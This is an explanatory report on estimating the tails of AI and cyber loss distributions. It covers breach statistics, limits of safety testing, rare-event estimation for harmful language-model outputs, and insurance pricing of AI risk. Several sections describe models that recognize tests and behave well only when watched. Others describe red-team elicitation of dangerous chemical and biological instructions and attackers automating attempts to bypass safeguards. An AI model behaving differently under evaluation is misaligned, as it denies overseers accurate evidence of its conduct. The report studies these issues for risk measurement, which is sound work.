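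Studies of data breaches disagree about the shape of the tail. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of personal records lost per breach follows a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that breach sizes follow a lognormal distribution. It also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over a decade, although many people believed they were getting worse. A few enormous breaches had created that impression, and a distribution with such extreme values will occasionally produce them even when there is no upward trend.

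Insurers worry most about events that hit many companies at once. Henderson and colleagues wanted to know how often such catastrophes happen, but only four events costing $1 billion or more occurred between 2020 and 2024. So they added smaller events of the same kind, which they call "cyber kittens". They used a language model to group insurance claims from those years that arose from a common cause. This gave them more than 150 events with at least two victims each, linked to over 5,000 claims. They left out losses confined to a single company, however large.

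Because the claims did not show the full economic loss, Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year. A power law with a tail exponent of 0.74 passed the test of Clauset and colleagues (p = 0.524). With that exponent, a tenfold increase in size makes an event 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both fit slightly better, but the differences could be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues used the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

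The biggest event in their data is the 2023 attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit. They estimate that an event 100 times as large happens once in 206 years on average and would cost about $200 billion. The standard deviation is 621 years, so the estimate is extremely uncertain. They also average waiting times across 10,000 resampled data sets, which makes the event look rarer than averaging the yearly probabilities would. For example, if one fit implies a wait of 50 years and another 1,950 years, the average wait is 1,000 years, but the average yearly probability is about 1%, or once in 97 years.

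Converting victim counts into dollars adds more uncertainty. Henderson and colleagues estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, cost $1.7 billion. Trout and colleagues estimate tens of billions of dollars in losses in the United States alone. The conversion also changes the tail exponent. If an event with ten times as many victims costs only six times as much, an exponent of 0.74 for victims becomes 0.95 for losses.

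The historical record suggests that the process behind cyber losses has changed. The power law fitted to 2020–2024 predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine events of that larger size, $10 billion, have occurred since 1998. Henderson and colleagues explain that 82% of the losses from cyber catastrophes fell between 1998 and 2004, when computer worms caused enormous damage. The fit therefore describes the tail only in 2020–2024, and AI could change the tail again.

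### A low p-value that counts against the fit

Elem and Talmon also fitted a power law to their data on cryptocurrency thefts. They report an exponent of about 1.33 and a p-value below 0.001, which they take to confirm that losses follow a power law. But in a goodness-of-fit test, such as that of Clauset and colleagues, a p-value that low clearly rejects the power law.

The size of the deviation supports this reading. The largest gap between the observed and fitted probabilities is 15 percentage points. If the 601 thefts followed a power law, a gap above 8 percentage points would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples.

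The concentration of losses does not match the fit either. Fewer than 50 of the thefts account for about 80% of the losses. If all 601 thefts followed a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.33, the largest 50 would account for only about 54% on average. The paper does not specify whether 1.33 is the tail exponent or the exponent of the density. If it is the exponent of the density, the tail exponent is 0.33, and the largest theft alone would account for about three quarters of the total on average.

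A power law may still describe the largest thefts, since small thefts can make a fit to all sizes fail. But Elem and Talmon do not report a threshold or compare the power law with a lognormal. In their data, a few thefts cause most of the losses, which is true of many distributions. The exponent of 1.33 should not be used as an estimate for cyber losses, let alone for AI harms.

### A fat tail or a growing scale

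Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses from a single AI incident appear to be rising. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature, saying they had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions. But Trout and colleagues also estimate that incidents per use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because incidents roughly doubled each year while use of AI grew about 4.5-fold a year. They consider the data behind this estimate too noisy for strong conclusions.

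The examples are weak evidence of a trend, because they are not the largest losses of each year and some of the amounts are still only claims in court. The pattern also depends on what counts as AI. The MIT Tracker, which includes older automated systems, lists a 2018 incident that harmed airplane passengers and crew, with a rating of 4 for physical harm.

The largest loss in a year also rises when incidents become more frequent, even if the distribution of their severity stays the same. Under a fixed Pareto tail, the largest of n losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If the number of incidents doubles each year, it is eight times as high after three years. The largest loss in a year is then typically eight times as large if α = 1 and 17 times as large if α = 0.74.

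A third possibility is that AI harms have a thin tail whose scale is growing, as people give AI systems more money to handle and more important work to do. The table gives the chance that a single incident causes a loss above 10,000 units under this tail and under two fat tails.

| Year | Exponential, mean doubles yearly from 512 | Pareto, α = 1, threshold fixed at 1 | Pareto, α = 1, threshold doubles yearly from 1 |
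|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 4 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 |

If the distribution of harms has a thin tail and a growing scale, a catastrophe can go from practically impossible to likely in a few years, whereas with a fixed fat tail the danger is present from the start and stays constant.

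Pooling data from several years can make a thin-tailed distribution with a growing mean look fat-tailed. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution whose mean doubles every year for ten years, from 1 to 512, and an analyst combines equal numbers of incidents from each year. About 22% of the pooled losses exceed 100 and 1.6% exceed 1,000, which resembles a Pareto tail with α = 1.1. But only about 1 in 3 billion exceeds 10,000. If the analyst extrapolated the Pareto tail, they would greatly overestimate the chance of such a loss during those ten years and, if the mean kept doubling, underestimate it a few years later.

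The sizes of ordinary incidents can help separate the two explanations. If the scale is growing, the median loss rises along with the largest one, whereas if the tail is fat and fixed, the largest loss rises as incidents accumulate but the median stays the same. An analyst could therefore divide each loss by the median for its year before fitting a tail, but AI incident databases do not have the loss amounts for ordinary incidents that this requires.

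Trends in reported incidents are not enough to show whether harms from AI have fat tails. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that reports of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories have increased every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This count may have grown because people use AI more or report more incidents. For toxic and malicious content, the share of incidents rated negligible has fallen in each of the past seven years, which is closer to evidence that typical severity is rising. But that share would also fall if people stopped submitting minor cases.

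## Can testing AI models replace a record of accidents?

Nobody has a good record of how much harm past AI failures caused, but developers can run a model millions of times before releasing it, so data on its behavior don't have to be as scarce as data on wars and epidemics. Testing is a good way to estimate how often a model produces a particular kind of output, such as instructions for making a poison. It reveals much less about failures too rare to show up in the tests, and almost nothing about how much harm a failure would do.

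### What a million clean tests show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of all other uses. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is then (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and the value of p at which it reaches 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After a million tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. For a model with a billion uses a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

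Unlike estimates of event sizes, this bound requires no assumption about the shape of a tail, but the tests have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts (the texts that users send to a model) 1,000 times each. Those million tests cover only 1,000 independent prompts. If some prompts nearly always cause a failure and the rest never do, then seeing no failures shows only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 prompts are dangerous. At a billion uses a day, there could still be up to about three million failures a day.

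A failure also counts only if the judge recognizes it, and in tests of this size the judge is usually another AI model. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests can put an upper limit on how common that kind is.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

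*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test whether a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average.

| Copies running in parallel | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
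| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant systems were so expensive. AI developers can run many more. With a million copies, the first failure would come after about 14 months, but one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

One could instead extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, the program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

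Progress from testing slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, by its 40th failure, had been tested for 22 times its average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. In data on some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so a clean record from before the fix is weaker evidence that the system is reliable after it. Retraining an AI model to correct a failure raises the same doubt, since it may also change the model's behavior on unrelated inputs.

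Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. An AI model that makes a few important decisions a year might qualify. AI agents that work on long tasks are much harder to test, because a million tests of an eight-hour task take eight million hours, or about a month with 10,000 copies running at once.

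Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the problem 20 years later. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the main doubts were now about whether the test setup was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers was correct. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required.

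### Forecasting from a small evaluation

When no test produces a failure, the results are all zeros, which leaves extreme value theory nothing to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace these yes/no results with a probability for each query. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to a given query shows the unwanted behavior. Even a query that the model almost always refuses may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The forecast has four steps:

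1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation.
2. Convert each one into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

If the line stays straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10^(−8) among 100 queries and 10^(−6) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^(−4.5).

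| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In 72% of cases the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average.

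The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all queries instead of just the most dangerous ones. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

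The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation. But a billion is four orders of magnitude more than 90,000, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. If a model misbehaves only on a phrase that appears in one query in 10 million, the phrase would probably not appear in either the small or the large sets. The model would then resemble the kinked tail, whose slope changes beyond the data.

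Even a correct forecast for the worst query understates the total risk. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, none looks dangerous on its own, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### Making rare failures common

Estimating the probability that a request elicits a harmful answer takes many samples if done by brute force. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

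To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then sample from this version and multiply each harmful answer by a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

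Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/1,000. If 50 of 500 samples are harmful, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful answers.

The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But those estimates came from 10,000 samples per request, so they could not confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. An estimate that low may be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely produces the particular harmful answers that the original model would give.

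Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% under the worst rewording. A single probability per question is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model will give harmful answers when thousands of people ask that question in their own words.

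They also used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%, a set about 2.3 times as large. Predicting a real deployment would be harder, because it would be far larger relative to the evaluation and would include new questions.

Later work looks for rare failures without first building a good unsafe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They repeatedly shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, judging by the model's activations. In their experiments, which included large modern models, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.

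*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why it is hard to train a separate model to spot half-finished answers that are more likely to end in failure. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each run, it takes about a million runs to get one example to learn from.

### Estimating a rare output without finding one

Importance sampling has to find some failures, which may be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular 256-bit code, but one can still estimate that code's probability as 1 in 2^256 by treating the outputs as random.

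The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants methods for estimating tail risk mainly for models that behave well whenever they suspect a test. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (ARC, 2024) argues that even a model that is very good at recognizing tests would occasionally mistake one for real use. Testers might never see such a mistake. But the probability of a deliberate catastrophe would still be much higher than for a harmless model, so testers could tell the two apart with even a rough estimate.

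Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind works on the activations just before the model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word):

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these activations.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records.
4. Calculate the share of these records that would make the model choose the target token.

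With 65,536 runs, this produces 4.3 billion combinations. If the target token requires an unusual value in each of the two parts, and each value occurs in one run in 10,000, the token would appear in about one run in 100 million. It would almost certainly not appear in the real runs, but it would appear in about 43 of the combinations.

The calculation is right only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. ARC gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 features of a model to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The probability of catastrophe is 10^(−40) if the features are independent, but 1 in 100 if the same kind of input activates all 20.

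Wu and Hilton tested their methods on language models with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained the true probabilities from 4.3 billion runs. Two versions of importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method, and all three beat plain sampling. However, before scoring the methods, they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

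Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and added a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one in ten artificial activation records passes at each of nine levels, the estimated probability of passing all nine is one in a billion.

| Method | Typical error for the rarest tokens |
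|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Finds no example and gives an estimate of zero |
| Recombining activations | Too high |
| Multilevel splitting | Closer to the truth on average, but more scattered |

The best method depends on whether underestimates are worse than overestimates. Multilevel splitting usually did better when Parulekar and Liu penalized both equally, and recombination did better when they penalized underestimates more. The true values are also uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu regard their estimates as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate, partly because some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text.

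ARC has since made more progress on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its averages, correlations and departures from a normal distribution, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and extending the method to trained networks is still an open problem.

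Nobody has shown that these methods work for the failures people worry about most. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the event they studied was a single output token. An AI agent carrying out a dangerous plan may produce thousands of tokens and interact with the outside world many times.

### Frequency without severity

All of these methods estimate how often a model behaves badly. The same chatbot instructions for making a poison may do no harm because the user was only curious, or may help someone kill thousands of people. There is too little data on the severity of AI harms to turn a failure rate into an expected loss. If the harm from each failure follows a Pareto tail with α at or below 1, the expected loss is infinite for any failure rate above zero.

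Reducing the failure rate makes large harms rarer if the distribution of severity stays the same. But that distribution may change, because developers find and fix the common failures first, and the rare ones that remain could be the most harmful.

### Real users, attackers and models that recognize tests

Failure rates also depend on what people ask. Suppose a model fails only on a type of request that makes up one in 10 million test queries but one in 1,000 real ones. It then fails 10,000 times as often in use as in testing. Jones and colleagues did not study such differences between test and real queries. They suggest building evaluations from past usage, but those evaluations cannot cover uses that people invent after a model improves.

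Attackers look for failures deliberately. If a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past a model's safeguards, someone who automates a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then share the successful prompt, and a failure that was rare in testing becomes common. The 3/n bound applies to prompts drawn at random, so it doesn't hold for prompts that people choose because they work. ARC adds that attackers may put more resources into searching for failures than the developer did.

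A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. For example, a newer model might attack less often than an older one in the same cybersecurity test, but also write more often that it is being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect better behavior, recognition of the test, or both.

A clean test record could be almost worthless if the model can recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes it is in real use, and it mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use. Then only about 1,000 of a million clean tests are informative, so the failure rate in real use could be as high as 0.3%, or three million failures a day at a billion uses a day. If the model never mistakes a test for real use, clean tests put no limit on its failure rate.

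## What AI risk estimates and insurance prices can rest on

Tests can show how often a model misbehaves, but estimating the losses from AI also requires knowing how large those losses can be. There is hardly any data on the largest ones, so researchers borrow a distribution from older technologies or ask experts for one. Insurers still have to quote a price, and they mostly protect themselves by limiting how much of the tail they cover.

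### The wait for a $100 billion loss

Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes 500 incidents a year with losses above $1 million, and that these losses follow a Pareto law with tail exponent α. A loss of $100 billion is 100,000 times the threshold, so losses above that size occur at a yearly rate of 500 · 100,000^(−α). The average wait for one, in years, is 1 divided by this rate.

| Tail exponent | Average wait for a loss above $100 billion | Chance of none in five years | Expected total loss per year, with each loss capped at $10 trillion |
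|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 years | 45% | $209 billion |
| 1 | 200 years | 97.5% | $8.6 billion |
| 1.5 | 63,000 years | 99.99% | $1.5 billion |

Every row has the same number of incidents, but the waits differ by a factor of 10,000 and the expected losses by a factor of about 140. Without the cap, the expected loss would be infinite in the first two rows.

A few years without a $100 billion loss are weak evidence about which row is right. If an analyst gives the three exponents equal weight and then sees five such years, the weight on α = 0.7 falls from 33% to 19%, while the weights on α = 1 and α = 1.5 rise to 40% and 41%. The estimated chance of a $100 billion loss in the following year falls only from 5% to 3%. It would take about 600 years without one to favor α = 1.5 over α = 1 by odds of 20 to 1.

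The sizes of smaller losses would be much more informative. Of the 2,500 incidents in those five years, about 100 would exceed $100 million if α is 0.7, about 25 if it is 1, and two or three if it is 1.5. A complete list of losses would make it easy to tell which of the three exponents fits best, but nobody has such a list for AI.

Even a complete list of losses would help only if the same power law held all the way to $100 billion. If α is 1 up to $1 billion and 2 beyond it, the average wait for a loss above $100 billion is 20,000 years instead of 200. In five years, only two or three losses would exceed $1 billion, too few to reveal the change in α.

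### Borrowing a distribution from older technology

A company that replaces part of a process with AI may have years of data on how the old process failed. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes starting from these data and adding a tail for failures that only AI would cause. In most runs, the model draws a cost or delay from the old process's distribution. With a small probability ε, it instead draws from a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ, whose tail exponent is 1/ξ.

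Perrier's example is an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Robots cut the average picking time from 10 units to 8, but they fail 2% of the time, and the delay then follows a Pareto distribution. The simulation compares the business with and without AI in all three steps.

| | Average without AI | Average with AI | Worst 5% without AI | Worst 5% with AI |
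|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps linked by correlations | 13.0 | 11.8 | 50 | 63 |
| Steps that switch between working and failing | 39.6 | 43.9 | 130 | 211 |

The "worst 5%" columns give the average result among the worst 5% of runs. AI makes this average worse in both versions but improves the overall average in only one. Perrier assumed that AI would have rare, severe failures, so these results illustrate the method and are not evidence about real AI systems.

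The tail depends on ε and ξ, which Perrier would let experts choose until there are enough data on AI failures. Doubling ε doubles the chance of every extreme delay, but raising ξ from 2/3 to 1, which lowers α from 1.5 to 1, makes a delay of more than 1,000 times the Pareto threshold 32 times as likely. Experts could also use data to correct ε sooner than ξ. With ε at 2%, 1,000 runs would contain about 20 failures, enough to estimate their frequency roughly, but the standard error in α would still be about 22%.

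Judgments of this kind can be wrong without anyone noticing. In the forecasting step, Perrier gives AI a 2% chance of an unusually large error and draws that error from a lognormal distribution with an average of 3.7. But ordinary AI forecasting errors in the model have a standard deviation of 10, so most of the errors meant to be extreme are smaller than a typical one.

### Writing disasters and asking underwriters to price them

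Data from older technologies can't cover disasters unlike any that those technologies caused. For these, *Dark Speculation* describes a method in which one team writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, then estimates its yearly probability and the resulting loss. Multiplying these two numbers for each scenario and adding up the results gives an expected yearly loss, which the teams revise as they add scenarios.

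The US Treasury already uses detailed scenarios for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* adds an AI example in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. Details like these help underwriters estimate losses, for example from the number of passengers, and show where someone could have stopped the attack.

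In this method, the tail depends on the estimates for the worst scenarios. Suppose nine scenarios each have a 1% chance per year and would cost $1 billion, while a tenth has a 0.1% chance and would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1.09 billion a year, of which the tenth scenario contributes $1 billion. If the underwriters lower its probability to 0.01%, the total drops to $190 million. They could not determine from any record of past events which probability is right.

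The mathematical model behind the proposal assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out Pareto tails with α of 1 or less. Its comparisons of variance require α above 2. The model also assumes that underwriters' errors average zero. If they all underestimate the largest losses, for example because they rely on the same past disasters, adding more underwriters won't correct the total.

The estimate leaves out events that nobody has imagined. Adding scenarios reduces this gap, but nobody can measure how much of it remains. *Dark Speculation* argues that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This is true for finding weaknesses to fix, but not always for estimating the expected loss, because including one wildly exaggerated scenario can cause a larger error than leaving it out.

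### From benchmark scores to expected damage

A third approach starts from what AI models can do. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest a model could solve, then estimated the chance that criminals using that model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company.

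The experts raised the probability from a baseline of 25% without AI to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. A probability can't exceed 100%, so improving this step can at most quadruple the expected damage if everything else stays the same. The study did not estimate the damage from each attack, which is where a fat tail would matter.

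A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. They calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

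Nine experts estimated how AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other kinds of attack, the estimates came from a language model that simulated five different experts.

The study models the number of attackers and the damage per attack with PERT distributions. A PERT distribution is a curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its average is (a + 4m + b)/6. The tail depends on b, which a computer fits to each expert's range of plausible values and stated confidence in that range. If the lowest damage is $100,000 and the most likely is $1 million, the average is $2.4 million when b is $10 million and $167 million when b is $1 billion. Damage above b is impossible in the model, so the expected loss is finite whatever the true tail looks like.

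The width of these ranges strongly affects the results. For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage was lower when attackers had access to the best models of 2025 than when they had no AI. Murray and colleagues explain that the language model predicted AI tools would hinder attackers, and that it also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than those in the calculation without AI. Narrowing a range that is skewed toward high values lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent drop in risk did not come from AI's effect on attacks.

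Human experts also disagreed much more about quantities such as damage than about probabilities. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

Comparisons can be more reliable than estimates of total damage. If AI doubles the number of attacks and leaves their severity unchanged, it doubles the expected damage for any tail with a finite mean. But if AI might also change how much damage each attack does, the comparison requires a judgment about the tail.

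Surveying experts directly about severity has the same difficulty. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk over the next five years. The points given to the top level show how likely an expert thinks catastrophic harm is, but not how large that harm would be. Suppose that this level starts at $100 billion and an expert gives it one point. The expected loss from such events is then at least $1 billion, but it is $11 billion if losses above $100 billion follow a Pareto tail with α = 1.1.

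### What insurance claims and prices reveal

Insurers see actual losses, but their records may not show which ones involved AI. Netzwoche's *KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe* (2026) reports that the insurer Allianz Commercial has found that AI-related claims already run into the millions and expects many more. Allianz also finds that it is often difficult to prove whether AI caused or worsened a loss. Trout and colleagues add that most AI risk currently falls under "silent coverage", meaning ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer may therefore pay for an AI failure and record it as a cyber or professional liability claim.

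Policy limits also hide the size of large losses. If a policy pays at most $10 million, a $10 billion loss appears in the claims data as $10 million. If losses above $1 million have a true tail exponent of 0.7, applying the Hill estimator to these capped payments gives about 0.87, which raises the estimated wait for a $100 billion loss in the earlier example from 6 years to 47. Analysts can correct for this if they know which claims reached the limit, but the corrected data still contain no information about the shape of the tail above $10 million.

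Prices are even weaker evidence about extreme losses, because a policy with a low limit can be cheap even when the risk of catastrophe is substantial. With the same limit of $10 million, the average payment per incident is $2.4 million if α is 1.5, $3.3 million if it is 1, and $4.3 million if it is 0.7. A fair price would therefore differ by less than a factor of two across the three exponents, while the chance of a $100 billion loss differs by a factor of 10,000.

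Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use the results of model tests to set prices, because AI changes too quickly for past claims to remain a good guide. Tests could help insurers estimate how often ordinary failures happen, which largely determines the price of a policy with a low limit. They would help much less in pricing a policy that covers losses in the billions.

### When pooling makes insurance more expensive

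Insurance normally works by pooling. Each member of a large pool needs less capital than it would alone, because unusually large losses for some members coincide with small losses for others. This advantage depends on how fat the tail of the loss distribution is. Suppose each of 100 insurers suffers one loss a year above $1 million, independently of the rest, and wants enough capital to cover its losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

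| Tail exponent | Capital for one insurer alone | Capital per insurer in a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $100 million | $24 million |
| 1 | $1 billion | about $1 billion |
| 0.7 | $19 billion | $139 billion |

A pool of 100 insurers is about 100 times as likely as a single insurer to suffer a loss above any given very large size. To be equally safe, the pool has to prepare for a loss 100^(1/α) times as large. With α = 1.5, that loss is 22 times as large, so each member's share is about 22% of what it would need alone. With α = 0.7, it is 720 times as large, so each member's share is more than seven times what it would need alone. The same effect made two bank departments need more capital together than separately.

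Losses cannot exceed the value of everything people own, so in principle their mean is finite and a large enough pool would reduce each member's risk. But the pool would need enough capital to absorb losses close to that limit, and no group of insurers has that much.

Limiting each payment solves the problem for insurers. If no policy pays more than $100 million, an insurer that covers losses with α = 0.7 on its own needs the full $100 million, because about 4% of losses reach the limit. If 100 such insurers pool their losses, each needs only about $19 million.

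Even with limits, pooling works only if losses are at least partly independent. If one fault causes all 100 losses at once, every member again needs $100 million. A study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, published in November 2026, suggests this could happen even when companies use different AI products. According to the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) tells insurance brokers that clients who use different providers may still suffer losses together.

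An insurer that counts providers may therefore overestimate how diverse its risks are. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026), a news report on the same study, adds that AI can amplify existing dangers and that such risks are becoming harder to price.

### Exclusions, limits and government backstops

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, and colleagues consider this understandable but worry that it leaves businesses without cover. They think companies could buy billions of dollars' worth of insurance that explicitly covers AI by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. For now, they recommend that insurers exclude losses many clients could suffer at once, such as those from a failure at a major model provider.

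*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) similarly predicts that, well before any government program exists, insurers will exclude failures of AI providers or introduce sublimits, which cap the total they pay for one kind of event. Companies in the same industry might also set up their own insurer to share the frequent, ordinary AI losses, for which data will accumulate, and buy outside cover for the larger losses in the tail.

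For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds (whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens), and government backstops. A government doesn't need to hold all the money in advance, because it can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over many years of taxes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds that a government backstop could cover more of the tail than any other option the paper compares, but considers a backstop politically unlikely for now because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

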